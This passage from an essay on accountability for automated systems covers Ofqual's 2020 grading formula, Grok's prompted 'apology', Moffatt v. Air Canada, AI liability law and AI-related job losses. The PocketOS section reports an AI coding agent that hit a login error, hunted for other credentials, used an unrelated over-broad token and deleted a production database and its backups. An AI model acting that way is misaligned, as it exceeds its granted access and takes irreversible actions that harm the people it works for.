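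Ofqual also made a choice about its rule for small classes. It expected the rule to raise results and could have offset this by marking larger classes down, but it decided that would be unfair to them and let the extra high grades stand. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools and colleges had classes small enough to keep their teachers' estimates outright, and the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the national forecast. In mathematics the figures were 9 per cent and 0.2 points.

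The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at fee-charging independent schools, by 2.0 at comprehensives and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Independent schools tend to have smaller classes, so the small-class rule probably explains part of their gain. Ofqual does not attribute the differences to the rule, however, and changes in who took each subject could also have contributed.

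Teachers supplied the rankings, and head teachers signed them off. The exam boards assembled the data and ran the calculation, as Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) obliged them to. The boards lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level estimates (about 281,000 of 718,276), mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2 per cent.

### What the restatement explains

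"A mutant algorithm almost derailed your grades" can be restated as a claim about people and a mechanism. Williamson asked Ofqual to keep grades close to those of earlier years. Ofqual designed a calculation that gave each school roughly its past results, except where classes were small. Teachers ranked their pupils, and exam boards used arithmetic to turn the rankings into grades. Johnson's version leaves out all of these people and choices. The same day, in FE News' *Boris Johnson and the ‘mutant algorithm’*, Kevin Courtney of the National Education Union called the affair a disaster that Johnson's "own Government created". His reply names the government but not Ofqual, and it doesn't explain why one pupil lost a grade and another kept hers.

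The restatement also allows better predictions than the word "mutant", which suggests only that something strange will happen. Before the results came out, someone warned in an email that the method would judge pupils on their school's record and would hurt improving schools. The email appears in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of messages released under freedom of information law. Its writer needed only Ofqual's outline of the method to see this. Someone with the formula could also predict that the losers would include strong pupils in large classes at schools with weak records.

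Knowing the choices also shows what people could have changed. Ofqual had simulated other thresholds for small classes, and estimated that thresholds of 10 and 20 would add 1.5 percentage points to the share of A-levels graded A or above, compared with 0.9 for the ones it chose. It could also have let schools make a case for an exceptional pupil. Either change would have raised the national results unless other pupils' grades fell, so Williamson's direction limited how far Ofqual could go.

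On 17 August, four days after results day, ministers and Ofqual gave way to protests and dropped that limit, without anyone having found and repaired a fault in the arithmetic. Each pupil received the teachers' estimate or the calculated grade, whichever was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The share of A-levels at A or A* rose by 13 percentage points compared with earlier results (Stacey, *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, 2020).

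### Nobody chose the pupil's grade

"The algorithm decided" conveys that no person decided any particular pupil's grade, which a list of choices can hide. Neither Williamson nor Ofqual's statisticians had ever heard of the best biology pupil in the class of 20. Her teachers knew her and ranked her first, but did not choose her grade. A writer restating the claim can add that no teacher, examiner or official picked it.

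In an ordinary year, too, nobody chooses a pupil's grade. Examiners mark the papers and exam boards set the grade boundaries. But the pupil writes the answers and can earn more marks with better ones, whereas in 2020 she could do nothing to get a higher grade than her school's record allowed.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines create a "responsibility gap". On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning while in use may come to follow rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot read. If it then causes harm, Matthias argued, neither the makers nor the operators meet these conditions, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so nobody is responsible.

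England's exam grades do not fit this description. The formula did not change with use, and a clerk with a spreadsheet and the right data could have reproduced any grade. Ofqual could have changed any step before results day. It also foresaw the harm. It wrote that any method would inevitably give some pupils lower grades than they would have earned in exams. Ofqual didn't know which pupils these would be, but responsibility doesn't depend on that. A water company that stops treating its water is responsible for the illness that follows, even if it can't predict which customers will fall ill.

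The case is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a result, each can blame another. Ofqual could cite Williamson's direction, Williamson could cite Ofqual's formula, and the exam boards could cite Ofqual's requirements. This makes it hard to say how much blame each deserves, but all of them had some control and knew roughly what would follow.

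Pupils also had nobody who could reconsider a grade on its merits. Williamson's letter of 31 March had asked for appeals about whether the boards had used the right data and applied the process correctly. The pupil at the top of the class of 20 had no grounds for such an appeal, because the data and the arithmetic were right. Two days before results day, Williamson promised appeals based on mock exams. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on 15 August but withdrew them within hours.

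Johnson blamed the software. Some laws now bar companies from using that excuse in court. Officials lost their posts, while Williamson remained education secretary for another year. Collier stepped down the day before Johnson's speech, and Labour accused ministers of treating her as a "fall guy", as PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson claims A-Level and GCSE results crisis was caused by ‘a mutant algorithm’* (2020) reported. The education department then announced that its most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater, would leave because Johnson wanted "fresh official leadership", according to The Canary.

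## "The chatbot apologised": who answers for what software says and does

Unlike the grades Ofqual's formula produced, a chatbot's output consists of sentences, often with "I" as the subject, and readers can easily take them for an apology, a promise or a confession. Some software also runs commands, so its output can destroy a customer's records as well as mislead her. In either case, the people affected want to know who answers for it.

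### An apology on request

In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for sexualised versions of photographs of real people, some of them children. Grok posted the results publicly. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) recounts the news coverage that soon followed. Newsweek's headline was that Grok "apologizes", CNBC's was that the bot was fixing its safeguards, and The Guardian attributed a promise to improve to xAI itself.

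xAI had issued no such statement. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The reply expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls, put it down to "a failure in safeguards", and added that xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters had asked xAI's press office for comment and received only its stock answer, "legacy media lies". Ball thinks that the agency's journalists then took Grok's post for a fuller statement, and that other outlets adapted their story. Reuters later amended it.

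An investigation would have meant checking things outside the conversation, such as which filters xAI had installed and why they let the image through. Grok produced its reply by a process that doesn't require opening a log or asking an engineer. A language model takes the prompt and any other text supplied with it, and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. After a request for a heartfelt apology that explains what happened, the likely pieces are those common in such apologies, which express regret, give a cause and promise to do better.

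Ball puts the information content of the reply at zero, which is slightly too low. Grok's replies can draw on other posts in the thread, so the date and description of the image may have come from there, and a reader could check them. The review is another matter. How much a text should change anyone's confidence that a review is under way depends on a ratio:

odds after reading = odds before reading × *P*(text | review) / *P*(text | no review)

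Here *P*(text | review) is the probability of getting that text if xAI is reviewing the matter, and *P*(text | no review) is the probability of getting it if xAI is not. If no news of a review reached the model's input, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the reader has learnt nothing from the text about whether there is a review. The ratio would be higher if xAI had put news of a review into the standing instructions that accompany every prompt, but there is no sign that it did.

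Other users showed how much Grok's output depended on the request. When one asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok generated text telling people who disliked the image to log off. Both replies refer to an image, but only the requested apology refers to a failure and a review. An investigator's findings would not change with the requested tone.

The reporters' mistake was easier to make because xAI had used the same account for a real apology. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that in July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, the xAI team posted a statement there blaming an update containing "deprecated code". The team could have checked what the update did, so its statement was evidence, even though the team had reasons to present the company favourably. To tell such a statement from a generated reply, a reader has to look further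 up the thread for a prompt. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism After Grok Chatbox is Used* attributed replies from the Grok account about "lapses in safeguards" to "the people behind Grok".

Parker Molloy, in The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, restates the headline to say that a user prompted a program and it produced likely text. She adds that Grok can't apologise because it isn't sentient. That may be true, but the restatement doesn't depend on it. xAI isn't sentient either, yet it can apologise through somebody with the authority to speak for it. A sentient stranger who wrote the same note at a user's request would not have apologised on xAI's behalf.

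"Grok apologised" can therefore be restated without a theory of minds. Users asked for sexualised images, and xAI had released software that made and published them. Another user then asked the software for an apology, and reporters presented the output as the company's position. People who believed the headlines would have expected the images to become rarer, while those who knew how the apology came about would have expected them to continue until xAI changed the software. In under five minutes on 6 January, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or undressed, according to a WIRED review that Techdirt quotes. On 14 January xAI announced that it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports.

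In the company's first official response, X's safety team had blamed the users who wrote the prompts and threatened to suspend them, without apologising for the software, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The users did choose to write those prompts, and some may have broken the law. But no user could have changed what Grok would produce for everyone else, as xAI did on 14 January.

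Lawyers can also mistake output for testimony. Ball describes a complaint against Google in which the publishers Hachette and Cengage cite an output of its Gemini model as confirming that a novel by N.K. Jemisin was in its training data. Gemini cannot look up its training data the way a person can usually recall whether she has read a book, because training leaves only the adjusted numbers inside the model. Long passages of the novel reproduced word for word would be much better evidence than the output cited in the complaint, since they are hard to produce without having had the text in some form.

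### An airline disowns its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot's words had been "misleading", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

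Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers records that the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". This is his summary, so it may make the argument sound bolder than the airline intended.

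To win, Moffatt had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation. First, the airline had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, and Rivers found that it did because Moffatt was its customer. Second, its statement had to be untrue or misleading, and the linked page showed that it was. Third, the airline had to have been careless. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Fourth, Moffatt had to have relied on the statement reasonably, and nothing on the site indicated that the linked page was right and the chatbot wrong. Fifth, relying on the statement had to have cost Moffatt money. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

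He rejected the airline's main argument, holding that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a fixed page. The argument looks weak even if one treats the chatbot as a person. An employer generally has to answer for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work, so treating the chatbot as a sales clerk would not have helped the airline. As Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court, so other judges do not have to follow the decision.

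This restatement can include almost nothing about the machine, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers could decide who should pay without that information, but nobody can tell from his decision whether the next customer would have seen the same sentence. A chatbot that picks from prepared replies will repeat a wrong one until somebody edits it, whereas a language model may give the next customer a different answer. The airline would need to know which kind it had before it could fix the problem.

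Reporters treated Grok's output as a statement by xAI. Air Canada disowned its chatbot's output, although customers had good reason to treat it as the airline's own. Asking who "spoke" causes confusion in both cases, so it is more useful to ask what the company deployed the software to do. Air Canada put its chatbot where customers went to learn the terms of a sale. xAI put Grok on X to write what users asked for, within limits, so an apology it wrote on demand was not a statement of company policy, though xAI was still responsible for what it had built and published.

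The cases would be more alike if somebody had relied on Grok's reply, for example by not reporting an image because xAI seemed to be dealing with it. Under Rivers's test, much would depend on whether the reliance was reasonable. That would be hard to defend if the person could see the request for an apology directly above the reply, but easier if they saw only the reply and remembered the real apology from July.

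### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database, the live records its customers used for bookings. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account headed "An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing." Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the tool "goes rogue".

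The tool was Cursor, a program for writing software, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a mismatch in the login details. The model's input at that point would have included the task and the error. Its output was text, including commands to search for other credentials and then delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, and Cursor passed those commands on.

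The deletion worked because the search had turned up a token, a string of characters that serves as a key, in an unrelated file. According to an account on bubbles.town, PocketOS had the token for adding and removing web domains, but the token also gave full authority to delete volumes. Railway's system accepted it and, without asking for confirmation, deleted the volume and the backups stored on it in nine seconds. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour crisis in which rental firms had to rebuild months of bookings by hand. Railway later helped to recover the data.

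The human part involves at least four organisations.

| Who | What its people chose | What another choice would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user) | Left the token where the agent could read it, and relied on backups in the same volume | A recent copy elsewhere would have made the loss small |
| Cursor's developers (tool maker) | Built the software that passed on the model's commands, and the rules for when it asks a person first | A request for approval would have put the deletion in front of somebody |
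| Anthropic (model maker) | Trained the model and sold access to it for this kind of work | A model more likely to stop and ask after a login error might never have used the token |
| Railway (cloud provider) | Accepted a token with full authority, asked for no confirmation, and stored backups with the data | A token limited to domains would have blocked the deletion, whatever the model's output |

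Crane blamed "systemic failures" by the companies that supplied his tools. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* adds that PocketOS had not realised how much the token allowed. This reduces PocketOS's share of the blame but does not remove it, since the company also chose where to keep its backups.

The Verge also warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. Crane's "confession" has much the same weakness as Grok's apology. If the earlier commands were still in the model's input, its output could list them correctly. But the input did not include why the model had produced them, so an explanation of its motives was just another piece of likely text. Cursor's and Railway's logs would be better evidence of what happened.

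"The agent went rogue" at least conveys that nobody asked for the deletion. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) uses PocketOS as an example of how such language makes software sound like a disobedient employee, and objects that "rogue" does not explain how the system got the power to do harm. The restatement does explain this, and it also warns other firms that one bad command can delete everything if an agent can read a token with full permissions and the provider asks for no confirmation. How likely a model is to produce that command is a separate question. An engineer who expected the model to "try to get the task done" might have worried about the token sooner than one who thought of it as a program that continues text.

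### What a defendant may argue

California's AB 316, a bill by the state assemblywoman Maggy Krell, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section only stops defendants from using autonomy as a defence. It does not deny that software can cause harm autonomously, and its definition of AI refers to a system's "level of autonomy". Krell herself described AI as acting when she announced the law. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to cases in which "AI has coaxed children into self-harm". Legislators can evidently hold companies answerable without changing how people talk about machines.

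The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. Suppose a rental firm filed a California lawsuit against all four organisations in the PocketOS case. Cursor's developers could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but they could point to Railway's token, and Railway could point to the way PocketOS stored it. The firm would still have to prove that somebody had been careless.

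A company that can't say "the model did it by itself" may recover part of that excuse by arguing that nobody could have foreseen that the model would look for another token. This resembles the responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described, but the defendant has to produce evidence about what its people knew and tested. The argument will also get harder to make after each widely reported incident.

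Other laws use the wording that critics of agentive claims want to avoid. Brookings notes that legislators have described tools as "making" consequential decisions, and recommends reserving "decide" for people and institutions. It replaces "AI verifies identity" with a statement that a named contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, with defined thresholds, that a named developer trained on specified data. Including institutions matters because, if only individuals could decide, a bank that rejected loan applications automatically could claim that there had been no decision for the law to regulate. Under Brookings's wording, the bank decides when it acts on the program's output, even if no employee reads the application.

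Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has argued for restatement more bluntly. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphising of these tools", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said companies had described their systems as beyond human control, but audit trails showed that the systems had carried out instructions. He thought existing law was enough to deal with this.

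Ferguson had been more lenient towards developers two years earlier, when he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalise Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*, Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose product. In 2025, with him as chair, the agency dropped the order. The two positions are consistent if responsibility falls on whoever gives the instruction. Rytr's customers would have asked for the fake reviews, whereas in the incidents the FTC is now examining, AI companies had given their own agents tasks in tests.

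That rule gives a strange result for PocketOS. The only people who instructed the agent were the ones who lost their data, and they had asked for a routine task in a test environment. Unlike a hammer, an agent can turn an instruction into further steps that its user never sees. Audit trails can show that an agent was working on an assigned task without showing that anybody asked for or expected the step that did the damage. The reports on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

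Ferguson's remarks were also not a ruling. The FTC's investigation of the industry became public on 30 September. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and on 26 October it called for testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

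Criminal law sets a harder test. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed in testimony to a Senate subcommittee that agents do not act independently of their creators. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If an agent breaks into a system during a badly contained test, restating the event in terms of people may show that several were careless and nobody intended the break-in. A prosecution for hacking might then fail, though a consumer-protection case could still succeed.

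### The nearest person may be the wrong one

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, protecting the technological system.

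One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as its designers intended, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

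The control room also had no direct gauge for the cooling water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water in the system. They switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. "Human error" usually meant the operators. Elish accepts that they made things worse, but other people had contributed too. Designers had given the operators misleading instruments, and managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks without shutting the reactor down to fix it. Managers had also told workers to test valves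 in a way that saved time and money, and regulators had paid too little attention to valve maintenance.

"The operators caused the meltdown" is a poor restatement because it stops at the people who were nearest, even though it has people as its subject and describes something they really did. PocketOS could make the same mistake by blaming the engineer who saved the token, who may have had no way of seeing what it allowed. Blaming the people who asked Grok for sexualised images was convenient for X, but they were not a crumple zone, because they knew what they were asking for and could have chosen not to ask.

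One answer to Elish's problem is to hold people responsible for what they control. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* considers a rule that would put the burden on the developers or users who create the risk, control the safeguards and hold the evidence needed to explain a failure. Such a rule would shift much of the blame for Three Mile Island from the operators to the designers and managers. It would also make xAI answer for Grok, and Air Canada for its chatbot's misleading reply.

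At PocketOS control was divided, so the rule needs a way to compare the parties. The American judge Learned Hand suggested one in 1947. On his test, a party is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is the chance of the loss without the precaution. Suppose a confirmation step costs ten cents' worth of a customer's time and reliably stops mistaken deletions, each of which would cost 100,000 dollars. Railway should then add the step if more than one deletion in a million would otherwise be a mistake. These figures are invented, but Railway can find the real ones more easily than any single customer can, because it sees every customer's deletions. More than one party can be careless under this test, and a court would then have to divide the damages.

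The National Law Review's rule borrows from product liability, under which a manufacturer can have to pay for a dangerous defect without proof that it was careless. Courts would first have to decide whether an AI agent is a product or a service, and what counts as a defect in software designed to act without supervision. A rental firm that had rebuilt months of bookings by hand would also have to persuade them that the rule allows damages for lost data.

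## "AI is taking jobs": restating a claim about the economy

"AI is taking jobs" is a claim about thousands of employers and millions of workers. A court can question everyone involved in deleting one company's database, but a writer restating this claim has to work out what people did from company letters, surveys and payroll records. The claim also combines two others, that people are losing jobs and that software now does their work, and either can be true without the other.

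### The reply that managers take jobs

In 2019 the technology journalist Brian Merchant collected headlines such as "Smart robots could soon steal your job" for Gizmodo, which had run similar ones. He wrote that the threat comes from management, not from robots, which don't apply for jobs or plot in warehouses. In his restatement, a chief executive wants to cut the operating budget by 15 per cent and has just heard a sales pitch for software said to do the work of thirty people in accounts payable. Boing Boing's *Stop saying "robots are coming for your job"* (2019) proposed a shorter version, "Your boss wants to replace you with a robot".

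Merchant's version is better because it mentions the seller and the executive's reason, and because "promises" leaves open whether the software works. Like Leo Marx, who objected to making technology the subject of verbs, Merchant thought the usual wording left readers with nobody to blame.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, also thinks that AI isn't to blame, but for a different reason. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports that he has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. He argued that until December 2025 it "was not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. A writer has to know what the software was doing to tell whether managers in a particular layoff replaced people with it, as Merchant describes, or dismissed people it couldn't have replaced, as Andreessen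 argues.

### Block lets 4,000 people go

Block runs the payment services Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. The shareholder letter that Block (2026) published with its annual results makes clear who decided this. Dorsey wrote, "We're reducing Block by nearly half", and explained why "I believe this is the right path". He is vaguer about the people leaving, who "are being asked to leave".

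Dorsey's main reason was that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", which treats the tools as agents. Briefly's *Jack Dorsey shrinks Block to 'intelligence-native' model, cutting 4,000 jobs* quotes him as adding that a much smaller team with Block's tools "can do more and do it better". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also wanted a flatter structure, clearer accountability and a focus on fewer projects, all of which a company can want without using any AI.

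There is much less detail about what the AI did. One of Dorsey's examples of AI at Block, Banking Dive reports, was a Square dashboard feature that advises sellers on menus, staffing and customers. Block offers that feature to sellers, so it doesn't show that software had taken over the work of anyone who was leaving. Block had also built an AI tool called Goose to help it run more efficiently, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Neither example shows which tasks the 4,000 workers had been doing, or what does them now.

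Dorsey may have had other grounds for the cut. Parameter puts Block's staff at 3,835 in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, so he may have been reversing pandemic-era hiring. Bloomberg adds that the share price had lagged, and that Block had been restructuring since 2024 and had already cut jobs in several rounds. The shares rose more than 20 per cent before the market opened the day after the announcement (Kurtenbach 2026). Executives have a motive to cite AI, because telling investors that it lets a small team do more sounds better than admitting they hired too many people. That motive doesn't show that Dorsey was insincere.

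"AI took 4,000 jobs at Block" can therefore be restated as "Dorsey decided to cut the staff by about 40 per cent, expecting those who stayed to do the work with AI tools and a simpler organisation." The restatement can't specify which of the former employees' tasks, if any, are now done with AI. Anyone who says that AI took the jobs, or that it was a pretext for the cuts, is guessing about those tasks.

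Later results will only partly settle the matter. Block's gross profit was $10.36 billion in 2025, and the company raised its 2026 forecast to $12.20 billion, which would take gross profit per employee from about $1 million to about $2 million. If Block meets the forecast without rehiring, either the tools worked or it never needed so many people. Comparing teams would give better evidence. If the tools made the difference, the teams that shrank most and still kept up with their work should be the ones whose tasks the tools can do.

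### What the layoff counts measure

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs records the reasons employers give, so it can't show how often firms cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, less than 5 per cent of that year's total. For the first eleven months of 2026, the figure was 142,393, or about 21 per cent, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). Over the same months, announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 per cent compared with 2025.

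The monthly figures vary a lot. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, which Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026) describes as the highest monthly total since tracking began. They then hardly mentioned it for three months, until November, when they cited it for 20,992 cuts. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71% e atingem maior nível* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the company, as saying that AI "came back with force" that month. The swings more likely reflect which large companies were cutting jobs and how they explained the cuts, since software did not get worse in the autumn and then recover.

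Somebody also has to interpret companies' explanations for layoffs. Challenger says in Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) that Procter & Gamble and Allstate "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" large cuts to AI. The count also covers announced cuts, which companies may make late or not at all.

Even if every attribution were right, the total would be small. In the last week of November, 181,000 Americans made a first claim for unemployment benefit. That was the lowest number since 1969, but it was still higher than the AI total for eleven months. Ben Ayers, an economist at the insurer Nationwide, told Marketplace that the claims consistently pointed to very few layoffs.

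### Jobs that nobody advertised

Employers can also cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, which layoff counts don't include. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for these missing hires in records from ADP, a payroll provider. They followed firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible the tasks are to automation by a language model, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

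Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have reached 110 per cent of its old level instead of 89 per cent, so the shortfall is 19 per cent (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent.

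The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Both "AI is taking jobs" and "your boss wants to replace you with a robot" therefore describe the wrong event. A more accurate claim is that employers hired fewer young people for work that language models can do. The part of the claim about people is hard to complete because, while Dorsey had to explain his layoffs to shareholders, a manager who leaves a junior post empty rarely has to explain it to anyone.

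Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment fell where people mostly used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and not where they mostly used it as an aid, which suggests that AI played a part. But employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and when the economists allowed for each occupation's share of graduates, that difference fell to 9.1 points. The standard error was 5.3, so chance could plausibly explain what remained. Something else may have been hurting graduate occupations. Or AI may be replacing what people learn at college, in which case allowing for education hides part of its effect.

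The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work has reduced junior hiring by making beginners harder to train. He points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Remote work explains little of the gap in the ADP records, which only narrows from 17.9 points to 15.2 after allowing for it. The timing is a better objection, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that occupations more and less exposed to AI were diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

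Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at UCLA, asked whether new graduates could find work in the summer of 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, and looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They compared the summer only with earlier summers, because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. The rate was 7.3 per cent, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent since 2022, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

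Both findings can be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, employment falls in an exposed occupation, but she isn't unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 per cent. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu warn that people who graduate in 2027 or later may fare worse if employers use AI more intensively.

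### When rivals automate

Saying "employers chose to hire fewer people" can overstate how much choice each employer had. Merchant conceded that executives may feel they have no choice because they answer to boards and shareholders, but he insisted that they still decide. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and said he would rather do it "on our own terms than be forced into it reactively".

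Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model of this pressure. Dismissed workers have less to spend, which costs every firm in the industry some sales. A firm that automates a post keeps the whole saving on wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales. Suppose there are *N* identical firms. Automating a post saves *s* and costs the industry *ℓ* in sales, and *k* measures how quickly each further post becomes harder to automate. Then:

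- the share of posts that each firm does best to automate, whatever the others do, is (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*;
- the share that would give the firms the highest profits together is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

In the illustration, software costs 30 per cent of a wage, so *s* is 0.70 of a wage. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30 per cent of any pay they lose, so *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35.

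Now suppose there are ten firms and *k* is 1. Each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its posts, although 35 per cent would be best for them all. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit rises by 1.2 per cent of its original wage bill, but it would have risen by 6.1 per cent if they had all stopped at 35. If one firm stopped there while the other nine went on to 66.5, its profit would fall by 3.8 per cent of the wage bill, so each firm does better by automating even though it can predict the result.

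The model shows that such a trap is possible, but not that employers are in one. It assumes at first that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The ADP records also show no mass displacement, so the lost spending is probably still small. Block doesn't fit the model well either, because its gross profit had just grown by 17 per cent and it could have waited. A call-centre contractor whose rivals have automated and cut their prices may not be able to wait. A fair restatement includes what the employer would have lost by refusing to automate.

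The restatement also has to include people outside the firm. In the model, firms would not keep a promise to limit automation, because each one gains by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the sales that other firms lose, which in the example is 0.315 of a wage for each automated post. Only legislators can impose that tax, and "your boss wants to replace you with a robot" doesn't mention them. Unlike "AI is taking jobs", it also doesn't convey that thousands of bosses face the same decision at once because the same software has become available.

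### Whether a company can decide

The subject of "Block decided to cut 4,000 jobs" is a company, but critics of claims that machines act want the subject to be a person. Like an algorithm, a company has no brain, so it isn't obvious why we may say that a company "decides" but not that an algorithm does.

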